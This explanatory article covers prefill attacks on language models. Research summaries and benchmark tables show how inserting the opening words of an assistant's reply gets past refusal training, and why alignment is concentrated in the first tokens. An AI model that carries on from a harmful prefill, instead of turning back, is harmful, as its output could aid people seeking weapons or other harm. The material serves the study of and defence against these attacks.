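# Recovery from harmful prefilled text: whether language models turn back to refusal in mid-response

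## What a prefilled response is and what counts as recovery

A large language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse seriously harmful requests, and the models usually do when they write the whole reply themselves. But whoever controls the software around a model can write the first words of its reply and let it continue from there. This inserted text is called a prefill, and a harmful prefill agrees to a harmful request or begins to carry it out. A model recovers if it turns from the harmful prefill to a refusal or a safe answer within the same response. Most models have tended to continue from the harmful prefill instead. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried prefills on downloadable models from six providers and got harmful answers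 from every model.

### One token at a time

At each step the network takes in the request, x, and whatever the reply contains so far, and it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, usually by a weighted draw, adds it to the reply and runs the network again. The token at step t therefore comes from the distribution

P( · | x, y(1), …, y(t−1) )

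where the dot stands for any candidate token and the bar means "given". The reply ends when the model produces a special token that closes its turn.

A language model takes in the whole conversation as one sequence, in which a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers, shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had developers write this sequence by hand as a single string, with a label before each human message and another before each reply. The string ended on the assistant's label so that the model would supply what came next. Developers now send a list of messages, each with a role. Either way, the sequence ordinarily stops just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

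A prefill goes after that marker. If someone inserts k tokens, the first token that the model contributes is

y(k+1) ~ P( · | x, y(1), …, y(k) )

with "~" meaning "drawn from". The number k is the prefill depth. This is the same distribution as before, and it has no term for where the first k tokens came from. In ordinary generation the model's own words return to it as input along the same path, as tokens in the assistant's turn. If a user happened to insert exactly the sentence that the model was about to write, everything computed afterwards would be the same. An inserted passage can differ from the model's own text only in its content and wording, for instance by agreeing where the model would almost certainly have declined. Any ability to notice an insertion has to rest on cues like that.

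A prefill also leaves the model's processing of the request unchanged. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the computation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, points out that the internal state at the end of the request is therefore bit-for-bit identical with and without a prefill. Jailbreaks that reword the request change that state. With a prefill, whatever the network has computed about the request's harmfulness is still there when the harmful continuation begins.

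### Where the probabilities come from

A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In that text, instructions usually follow a sentence that promises them. The model therefore tends to continue a response in the direction it has already taken, which is called autoregressive consistency. Struppek and colleagues explain the attack similarly, saying that the inserted opening implies compliance and makes refusal tokens less likely to follow.

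Developers then turn the base model into an aligned model, one that is helpful and refuses harmful requests, and they usually combine several kinds of training to do it:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example requests with good answers and raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the tokens before it.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.
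- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them with a program or another model, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Researchers often measure how far such training has moved a model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the next token v, it is the sum, over all v, of P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) ). Suppose that at the start of a reply the aligned model gives refusal a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 10%, with the rest going to compliance. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then about 1.76, using natural logarithms. If both models give refusal a probability of 1% twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the divergence there is zero, which means safety training has not changed the probabilities at that point. Alignment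 that changes the probabilities mainly at the first few tokens is called shallow alignment. Developers also use KL divergence during training, as a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one.

### Why prefilling exists and who can do it

Prefilling began as a convenience. One example in Anthropic's developer reference page *Create a Message* is a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun. The developer starts the reply with a few words ending in an open bracket, so the next token has to be the letter of an answer. An older Anthropic guide recommended prefills for skipping preambles, forcing structured formats such as JSON, and keeping the model in character during role-play.

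Evaluators also use prefills. In a misalignment-continuation evaluation, they give a model a transcript in which earlier turns attributed to it describe misconduct, and they observe whether the model continues it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several safety methods that depend on inserted text. The paper traces the hostile use of prefills to 2023 work by Vega and colleagues, who called it a priming attack.

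Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can prefill its response. The user's own machine assembles the sequence of tokens, so no provider can block the prefill, and the user can turn off any input or output filters. A hosted model accepts prefills only if the provider's programming interface (API) allows them. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface.

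According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Mythos Preview and models from Claude 4.6 onward no longer accept a partly written reply as the last message. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* states that such a request fails with error 400 and a message that the conversation must end with a user message. Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. It does not cite harmful prefills, but it lists steering around unnecessary refusals among the former uses, and an opening that gets past an unnecessary refusal could presumably get past a warranted one.

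The restriction does not apply to earlier models, but Anthropic plans to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026 and Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. That leaves Claude Haiku 4.5 as the only model on its current list that accepts prefills and has no retirement date. Newer models accept a prefill only after a model declines partway through a response. The developer can then pass the partial text to a substitute model as the opening of its turn, using a token issued with the refusal that authorises that single prefill. Developers may still place invented assistant messages earlier in a conversation, where a user message follows them and the model starts a new turn. They may not edit the model's reasoning in its latest message, and the API rejects edited reasoning blocks.

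Outside researchers can therefore no longer test recovery on the newest Claude models by simply prefilling a harmful response. They can still do so on open-weight models, which are also the models that attackers can prefill without permission.

### Four ways a response can go on

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked flat while the neighbour is on holiday. Someone has already written the start of the model's reply, a sentence that agrees to help and introduces a list of steps.

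In a *full continuation*, the model lists what to bring, what to do to the lock, and how to avoid being seen. In an *immediate refusal*, the model declines from its first new words, so the reply agrees in one sentence and refuses in the next. In a *delayed refusal*, the model writes two of the steps before declining. In *hollow compliance*, the model keeps the confident tone and the numbered list, but its steps, such as choosing a good moment and using suitable tools, are too vague to help anyone break in.

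Immediate and delayed refusal both count as recovery, but delayed refusal is less safe because the user still has the steps that came before it. How much that matters depends on the request. Two vague remarks about locks are of little use, while the first half of a dangerous technical procedure might be most of what the user needed. A response can also recover without an explicit refusal, for example by changing course to suggest that the user call a neighbour or the landlord. Hollow compliance is not recovery, because the response never changes course. The model may lack the knowledge to do better, in which case a more capable model with the same tendency to comply would have produced a full continuation.

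Researchers usually summarise such tests by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer. Scoring methods differ in what they count as harmful. Kwon detects refusals by searching for phrases from a fixed list, which is quick and repeatable but counts an answer as a success for the attacker even if it agrees to help and then provides nothing harmful. Kwon also checked the content of the attacked outputs from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that 94% of the non-refusals were coherent harmful text and that deflection was rare. However, a model of that size may well write fluent instructions that would not work.

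Struppek and colleagues instead had a second language model grade each response from 0 to 5 for how far it would help someone do harm, and they required at least 4 for an attack to count as successful. That grader also sorted harmful outputs into categories, two of which, "partial enabling information" and "failure to fully refuse", fall between a clean refusal and a full answer. A third model labeled each response harmful or not, and in the main results an attack succeeded only if both judges agreed that it had. Neither judge saw the prefill, so harmful text that the attacker supplied didn't count against the model.

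| Outcome | Scored by refusal phrases | Graded for real help | Recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full continuation | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | No |
| Immediate refusal | Attack fails | Attack fails | Yes |
| Delayed refusal | Attack fails, if the search reaches the phrase | Depends on what came before the refusal | Yes |
| Hollow compliance | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | No |

Subtracting an attack success rate from 100% therefore does not give the recovery rate. With graded scoring, the remainder includes hollow compliance and leaves out delayed refusals that came too late. Output length also matters, because a test that cuts the response off after a sentence or two will record a delayed refusal as a full continuation.

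The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. Struppek and colleagues used 23 kinds of prefill with five variants of each. One of their measures uses only the most effective kind and counts a request as a successful attack if any of the five variants works. Another counts a request as a successful attack if any of the 115 attempts works. If a model gave a harmful answer 2% of the time, independently on each attempt, five attempts would succeed on about 10% of requests and 115 attempts on about 90%. A success rate is therefore close to meaningless without the number of attempts, and a comparison with unprefilled requests is fair only if those get as many attempts, as they did in this study.

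### Rejecting the text and recognising who wrote it

A model's refusal to continue a harmful opening doesn't by itself show that the model noticed someone else had inserted the text. A model can treat the opening as its own earlier work and still reject it as harmful, much as a person might stop in mid-sentence and apologise. It can also correctly report that someone else wrote the opening and continue it anyway.

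Wang and colleagues measure detection and resistance separately. A model detects a prefill when it correctly reports that earlier text in its turn was inserted. It resists when its continuation moves away from the prefill and back towards its usual behaviour, whether or not it reports the insertion. Recovery from a harmful prefill is therefore a case of resistance, at least for a model that would normally refuse the request.

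Harmful text makes it hard to distinguish resisting a prefill from detecting one, because safety training gives the model a reason to refuse no matter who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues therefore used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven rephrasings, then inserted an opening of about 25 words that argued for the other side. They counted a return to the model's original preference as resistance. To test detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text came from somewhere else. In Claude Opus 4.5, the two measures disagreed in roughly a third of trials or more, depending on how the text was inserted.

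A transcript in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, shows that outside a benchmark, too, a model can recover from prefilled text while still treating it as its own. In one training exercise, the developers had filled in many turns of an increasingly emotional conversation in which the assistant traded invented personal stories with the user. When the model took over, it stopped, called the stories dishonest, and considered whether someone was testing it. But it still referred to the stories as things it had said, and apologised for them.

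## Why refusal is mostly decided in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model that Meta released in 2023, the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. It began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues argued that refusal depends mostly on these few opening words, so alignment in current models is, in their view, shallow. Much of the later work on harmful prefills starts from this claim, and ICLR (2025), a major machine-learning conference, named the paper one of its three Outstanding Papers.

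### The experiments behind the claim

If the opening words mostly decide whether a model refuses, supplying them should make a model safe even without safety training. Qi and colleagues tested this on base models, with GPT-4 judging whether each reply was harmful. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply was prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same words cut base Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Four other refusal openings were less effective, leaving rates between 2.7% and 16.4%, but even the worst of them removed about three quarters of the harmful answers. The aligned versions of the two models scored 0% and 2.1% without a prefill. A short phrase is therefore enough to bring a base model close to an aligned one, presumably because the base model learned in pretraining that text which begins by declining seldom goes on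 to help.

This shows that training could produce safe behaviour only by raising the probability of a refusal opening. To test whether alignment training works this way in practice, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to all 330 requests. They then ran each answer through the aligned model and the base model, and computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at every position. Since both models processed the same text, any difference came from training. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

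The KL curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the drop would probably appear on harmless text too. Lin and colleagues, cited in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), found that the differences between aligned and base models shrink in general as a response gets longer. As the text grows, it constrains what can come next more tightly, so the two models' predictions have less room to differ.

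Qi and colleagues tested this more directly with prefills. They began the aligned model's response with the first k tokens of each of the same harmful answers, then let the model continue. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate rose from near zero with no prefill to 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Each rate is an average over three runs, not the share of requests for which at least one run succeeded. Most of the increase comes within the first 5 tokens, and the rate barely rises after 20.

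With 40 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, the aligned model still failed to produce harmful content in 43% of cases. The attack therefore succeeded less often than it did against the base model with no prefill, where the rate was 68.6%. Some of the aligned model's failures may be hollow compliance rather than recovery. Still, safety training seems to have had some effect at later positions, so "mainly" in the definition of shallow alignment doesn't mean "only".

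In a fourth set of experiments, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the finished model Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model's errors and the changes made by training were both largest at the first few tokens. Two update steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4%, and six steps raised it to 87.9%. The team then repeated the attack with a training objective that strongly penalised changes at the first five tokens and only weakly penalised later ones. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 88.9% harmful answers for Llama and 81.6% for Gemma, while the modified objective reduced these figures to 4.6% and 1.9%. Protecting five tokens would be unlikely to preserve nearly all refusals if refusal depended on the whole response. The test requests had no prefill, however, so the model was free to open with the refusal that the new objective had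 protected.

Qi and colleagues explain several other jailbreaks in the same way. Some attacks search for a string of characters to append to the request, usually one that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Others sample many replies at high randomness until one opens with something other than a refusal. Both kinds of attack target only the start of the reply, which is enough if alignment is shallow.

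### How suppressing one token can hide the remainder

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Write h for a harmful answer to the request x, and h1 for its first token. Then

P(h | x) = P(h1 | x) × P(rest | x, h1)

Safety training needs to make a harmful answer unlikely, and it can do this by lowering either the probability of the answer's first token or the probability of the rest given that token. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which training lowers the first probability to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never gives the harmful answer in ordinary use, but anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest with certainty.

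The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose model A begins a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and completes it with probability 0.8 once it has begun. Model B begins with probability 0.8 but completes with probability 0.001, because it nearly always stops itself after the first token. Real answers are long, so any particular one is far less probable than this. Both models give the harmful answer 0.08% of the time, so sampling complete replies and counting the harmful ones doesn't distinguish them. With a one-token prefill, the harmful answer has already begun, so model A completes it 80% of the time and model B 0.1% of the time.

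Nobody would want to deploy model B, which starts complying with most harmful requests before refusing. What Qi and colleagues call deep alignment requires that, however many harmful tokens a response already contains, the probability of the rest stays low. A model can pass an ordinary safety test even if these probabilities are high, as long as it is unlikely enough to start a harmful response.

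### Why training rarely reaches past the opening

Usual training data contains almost no examples of what to do after a harmful opening. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or select good answers to harmful requests, and a good answer refuses from the first word. It would be odd to write a reply that gives the first step of a crime and then declines. The model's behaviour after a harmful opening therefore depends on what it has learned from other text.

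In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training can penalise only the harmful ones it produces. Once a model refuses at the first word almost every time, it almost never samples a reply that opens harmfully, so training has little chance to penalise what follows such an opening. This is the exploration argument, named after the term for a learner trying actions it would not normally take. Qi and colleagues state it in a few sentences and leave a formal treatment to later work.

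A rough calculation shows how weak the training signal becomes. Suppose that a reply has opened harmfully and that the model now turns back to refusal with probability q. Let a be the probability that the model opens harmfully in the first place, and let r be the difference in reward between turning back and carrying on. Training adjusts the model by following the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each quantity would improve the expected reward. For the logit of turning back (the raw score that the network converts into a probability), the gradient is

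a × q × (1 − q) × r

With q at 0.5 and r at 1, this is 0.25 for a model that always opens harmfully and 0.000025 for a model that does so once in 10,000 replies. A training run for the second model might not contain a single such reply. Early in training, before the model has learned to refuse, a is larger and later positions get some signal. But the opening gets a strong signal at the same time, and as soon as it improves, the signal at later positions fades.

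*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves a related result for gradient-based alignment. The training signal concentrates at the positions where a response's harmfulness is decided, and it vanishes after them. Young calls this cut-off the harm horizon. It corresponds to r being zero in the formula above. If a judge will mark the reply as harmful whatever follows, the model gains nothing by turning back, however often it is trained on harmful openings. Sampling more of them would therefore not be enough to teach recovery. The reward would also have to differ between a harmful answer that stops early and one that runs to the end.

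The exploration argument applies only partly to preference optimisation, because the worse answer in a pair can be harmful, so the model does process harmful text during training. However, the most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), scores each answer as a whole, by adding up over all tokens how much training has raised the log-probability of the better answer and lowered that of the worse one. It then multiplies the gradient at every token by a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the total gap between the answers grows. The model can widen this gap by changing its predictions for only the first few tokens, and the weight then becomes small at every token, including later ones where training has hardly changed the predictions.

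The preference pairs used in training may make this worse. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, truncated the responses in preference datasets at various points and trained models on what was left. They found that the signal distinguishing the preferred answer is often in its early tokens. They studied preference data in general, but the pattern seems especially likely for harmful requests, since a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first word.

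### The gradient argument

The exploration argument explains why a model gets little practice after a harmful opening. Lyu and colleagues instead ask why training a model on a complete refusal of several hundred tokens changes mostly the beginning of its response.

One proposed explanation is autoregressive consistency. After processing "I cannot", a base model already predicts something like the rest of a refusal, so training on that text changes the model little.

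At each position, supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of this loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1, which has size 1 − p. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the gradient there has size 0.95 and pushes the model strongly towards that word. If the model gives a later word in the same refusal a probability of 0.98, the size is 0.02, nearly fifty times smaller.

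Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem, in five steps:

1. They assume that after some position in each training response, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. They assume this for refusals and for harmful answers alike.
2. A nearly certain distribution barely moves when the logits change. The table of derivatives of every token's probability with respect to every logit has entries whose squares sum to less than 2ε.
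3. The model's parameters affect its probabilities only through the logits. If C limits how sensitive the logits are to the parameters, the gradient of the late probabilities with respect to the parameters is smaller than C × √(2ε).
4. The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and DPO are sums of terms of this kind, one for each token. The late terms are therefore small, and the early terms dominate.
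5. A small update leaves the late probabilities almost where they were, so the assumption still holds afterwards with a slightly larger ε. Repeating the argument over a limited number of small updates, they conclude that the aligned model ends up close to the base model at late positions.

Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and computed the probability that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the actual next token at each position. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply over the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5, far from certainty.

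They acknowledge the gap but note that many different words could continue a sentence in open-ended prose equally well, so 0.5 on one exact token is already high. They describe the result as support for a "soft" analogue of the assumption. That seems a fair description of the model's behaviour, but the theorem rules nothing out at the measured probabilities. With ε at 0.5, the bound in step 2 is 1, and the squares in that table sum to less than 1 for any probability distribution.

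This also weakens the simple calculation. If a late token has a probability of 0.5, its gradient has size 0.5, which is about half of the 0.95 at the opening rather than a fiftieth of it. A refusal has far more late tokens than early ones. If five early tokens each contribute 0.95 and 200 late tokens each contribute 0.5, the early sizes add up to 4.75 and the late sizes to 100.

A weaker version of the argument may still hold, because gradients from different examples can cancel. Suppose the base model gives a word a probability of 0.5 at some point in a refusal, and about half of the refusals in the training data use that word there. Training pushes the word's logit up by 0.5 when it appears and down by 0.5 when another word appears. Over many examples the pushes balance and the model stays where it was. In this version, the base model can be uncertain about the later text of a refusal,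 as long as it predicts that text about as well as possible, leaving training nothing systematic to correct. The refusal-opening experiment of Qi and colleagues suggests that base models come close to this, since they continue an opened refusal so reliably. But the theorem doesn't cover this version, and a training set with a distinctive style would still leave something to correct at later positions.

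The gradient argument is also incomplete for supervised fine-tuning, where it explains only why the later tokens of a *refusal* change little. The later tokens of a harmful answer never appear in that training, so the lack of examples is enough to explain why the model changes little at those positions, without appealing to autoregressive consistency. The gradient argument adds the most where training does include harmful answers, as DPO can.

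### Incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also attribute shallow alignment to weak gradients at later positions, but they trace the weakness to position itself. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger signal because they have shorter chains of dependency behind them. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes mainly to its own term. Safety training therefore begins to change the model's preferences throughout the response but completes the change only near the start.

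A refusal that follows forty tokens of harmful text can distinguish the two accounts, because it comes late in the response and the model gives it a low probability. The model should learn from it slowly if late position weakens learning, but fast if predictability does. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on such recovery examples, using only 256 harmful requests, its divergence from the base model rose substantially at later positions, which favours the predictability account. The dependency-chain part of the positional account is also hard to reconcile with how a transformer works, since the loss at the two-hundredth token passes back through the same number of layers as the loss at the first.

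Bach and colleagues counted base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. KL divergence can't provide this count. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found about 45 such tokens per position at the start of replies to harmful requests with harmful prefills, and about 30 at the start of replies to harmless requests. From the fifteenth position on, the counts were about 35 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves.

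These counts may not show incomplete learning. Probabilities sum to one, so a model that raises some tokens has to lower others, and even a perfectly aligned model would leave many base-favoured tokens. The count is also highest at early positions, where safety training has done the most. Bach and colleagues attribute the early tokens to competition between the base model's preferences and the aligned model's, and the late ones to a lack of signal, so they interpret the same indicator in opposite ways depending on its position. The count falls on harmless requests too, from 30 to 25, which again suggests that part of the decline is unrelated to safety. The two models also come from different releases, so some of the differences between them may not come from alignment.

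Their intervention is more persuasive. Bach and colleagues ran the base model alongside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during generation and lowered the logit of each token the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models. In effect, this exaggerates the changes made by alignment. With harmful prefills of four tokens, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general benchmarks moved by less than two points, but the score on ToxiGen, which tests recognition of toxic text, fell by almost five.

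Alignment must have changed something after a harmful opening, or there would have been nothing to exaggerate. The model apparently still favours safer continuations at that point, but too slightly to outweigh the influence of the preceding text. This fits the flat part of the prefill curve, where a substantial minority of replies were not harmful even after forty prefilled tokens. Four tokens is a short prefill, though, and the effect may be weaker further into the response. In the unmodified model, the KL divergence on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 at late positions, which is small but well above zero.

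### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Autoregressive consistency leads a base model to continue a refusal once someone supplies the opening, and an aligned model to continue a harmful answer in the same way. Nothing about this tendency is specific to the start of a reply, and Lyu and colleagues tested whether the middle is vulnerable too. They inserted a short harmful span at a random point in a ready-made refusal and had the model continue from there.

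The models often abandoned the refusal. For Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, the success rate on HEx-PHI was above 75%, and it generally rose with the length of the span. Lyu and colleagues counted a success when none of a set of common refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. This rule counts hollow compliance as success and misses any later refusal, which may partly explain why their rates exceed the 57% found for prefills on the same benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge. Even if the scoring inflated the rates considerably, many tokens of explicit refusal did not reliably protect a model against a few tokens of harmful text placed after them.

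Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth of alignment is not the underlying problem, but their experiment alone doesn't quite establish this, because shallow alignment would produce the same result. Late in a response, a shallowly aligned model behaves much like its base model, which tends to continue harmful text. Shallow alignment also means that an early decision to refuse determines the response only as long as the text that follows is consistent with it.

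A comparison between models trained on recovery examples counts against depth as the whole explanation. This training, introduced by Qi and colleagues, teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening, which makes its alignment deeper in their sense. After Lyu and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful openings of 25 tokens succeeded on 3.8% of requests, while harmful spans of the same length inside a refusal succeeded on 18.4%. The second figure is still far below the rate without this training, so much of the protection carried over. But if the model had simply become safe down to a certain depth, the two figures should have been closer. It seems to have learned to recover best when harmful text appears at the start of a response, as it did in the training examples.

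Counting tokens from the start of the response gives an incomplete measure of safety. A better measure would be how likely the model is to continue harmfully from any partial response. This is harder to test, since partial responses vary without limit and a prefill at the start is only the simplest kind. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, likewise called deep alignment necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

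### Making the early decision deliberately

Safety training can affect a whole response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes safety training that works through a model's reasoning. The KL divergence from the model before that training, measured at each position, stayed high on safety data through the reasoning and into the final answer, but stayed very low on general data. Safety training therefore doesn't have to produce shallow alignment. High divergence shows that a model's predictions have changed, but not whether they have changed towards refusal. Researchers still have to prefill the model to find out whether it recovers.

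Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. They argue that if a short span near the start settles the rest of the reply, a developer can have the model use that span to state an explicit decision. Their models begin every reply by assessing what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then write a label, such as comply or refuse, before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards the right label. In one version, a simple rule checks the label against whether the training conversation was built around a harmful request, so no second model has to judge the reply.

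The aim was to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. With the rule-based reward, the average share of safe replies across five benchmarks of such attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal also rose on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

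Ma and colleagues repeated the position-by-position KL measurement and got a different curve. The divergence between the trained model and an untrained model with the same instructions spread over the positions where the assessment would come, peaked near where the decision would come and then faded, instead of being highest at the first tokens. Their comparison differs from that of Qi and colleagues because the untrained model was already an aligned chat model, so the curve shows only what the extra training added. They computed the divergence on ordinary replies from the original chat model, which contain no assessment or label, so the peak lines up with where a decision would usually fall, not with an actual decision in the text.

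Their direct interventions are better evidence that the label controls the reply. On 104 held-out attack conversations, they replaced the model's deliberation with one ending in a label they chose. Forcing the label "refuse" made even the untrained models safe in every case, much as a refusal opening had done for base Llama-2. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones, so training had evidently changed the reply as well as the label. In a separate test, they trained the model only on the text up to the decision, not on the reply, and it still became more robust. Removing the decision line from the format did more damage than any other change they tried. With the assessment but no label after it, Llama did worse against human-written attacks than it had with no defence.

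An explicit decision is also less likely to change by chance. Ma and colleagues sampled twelve replies to each of 104 plainly harmful requests under varied sampling settings. The untrained Llama occasionally switched its label to "comply", and about two thirds of those replies were harmful. The trained models almost never switched.

Ma and colleagues tested prefilled text by forcing the label "refuse" and then inserting the first tokens of a harmful reply after it. In the untrained models, a handful of tokens removed most of the safety the label had provided. The trained Llama held up well against short insertions and weakened gradually as they grew longer. The trained Qwen3 did only slightly better than the untrained one, and the difference disappeared with longer insertions. Ma and colleagues designed the method against attackers who control only the user's side of the conversation, and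 they say it fails against an attacker who can prefill any amount of the model's reply.

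## How often current models turn back to refusal

Most of the rates so far come from small models that developers released in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI published a test of 50 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Thirteen were base models and 37 were aligned models, most of them reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before their final answer. With prefills, almost every model gave a harmful answer to almost every request at least once in 115 attempts. Refusal therefore gives little protection against a persistent attacker, but the models could still have recovered in most attempts, since one harmful answer per request was enough to produce this result.

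### Results by family and size

The main set of requests, ClearHarm, has 179 items, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Models could write up to 4,096 tokens, which left room for a late refusal. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one attempt produced an answer that both automated judges rated harmful. For each model, the five-attempt columns show results for the most effective kind of prefill or, without prefills, the most effective group of five attempts.

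| Model (developer) | No prefill, 5 attempts | No prefill, 115 attempts | Prefill, 5 attempts | Prefill, 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct (Meta) | 23.5% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 44.1% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (DeepSeek) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
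| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct (Alibaba) | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking (Alibaba) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefill in the reasoning trace (OpenAI) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefill in the final answer, no reasoning (OpenAI) | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking shows the effect of a prefill most clearly. Without one, 115 attempts produced harmful answers to fewer than a tenth of the requests, while five attempts with the most effective kind of prefill produced them for more than nine tenths. Prefilling made less difference for DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama models, because they often answered harmful requests without it when asked enough times.

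The results were similar on StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 requests on subjects such as disinformation, hate and illegal goods. In 115 prefilled attempts, every model in the table gave harmful answers to at least 90% of these requests, apart from Qwen3-Next Thinking at 79.6% and gpt-oss-120b at 18.5% when the prefill was in its reasoning trace.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that size alone does not make a model more robust. Most models score close to 100% on the 115-attempt measure, so it can hardly show an effect of size, but the five-attempt measure supports the conclusion. Among the Llama 3.1 Instruct models, the five-attempt success rate without a prefill fell from 67.0% at 8 billion parameters to 36.3% at 70 billion and 23.5% at 405 billion. With a prefill, the three rates were 93.3%, 93.3% and 91.1%, so the larger models' much greater ability to refuse from the first word hardly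 carried over to refusing after a harmful opening. Larger models also tend to write more competent answers, including harmful ones, so the scoring may hide a small improvement in recovery. In one family of reasoning models, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the largest model did worst, with a 115-attempt rate of 84.4%, compared with 69.8% for the smallest.

Without a prefill, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave a harmful answer to 53.6% of requests in five attempts, more than twice the rate of the aligned version. With a prefill, its rate was 89.9%, slightly below the aligned model's 91.1%. The prefill removed all of the measured benefit of alignment training, as shallow alignment would predict. The comparison is a little unfair to the aligned model, because a base model follows instructions less well and some of its attempts at a harmful answer will be too poor to count.

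### Two partial exceptions

Struppek and colleagues single out Qwen3-Next Thinking as evidence of progress. With the most effective kind of prefill, five attempts succeeded on only about a third of the requests. Much of this advantage, however, depends on the rule that both judges must rate the same answer harmful. The five-attempt success rate is 87.7% using only the judge that grades answers for real help, and 97.2% using only the other judge. The corresponding rates for Qwen3-Next Instruct, a version of the model that does not write a reasoning trace, are 88.8% and 99.4%, so either judge alone would make the two models look almost equally vulnerable. They look different when both judges must agree because the judges usually agreed about the Instruct model's answers and often disagreed about the Thinking model's.

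The way the Thinking model fails may explain the disagreement. In successful attacks on it, the harmful text usually appeared in the reasoning trace, and a refusal often followed in the final answer. The grading judge was instructed to count harmful content even if a refusal came before or after it. The other judge uses its own built-in rules and may treat such mixed responses differently.

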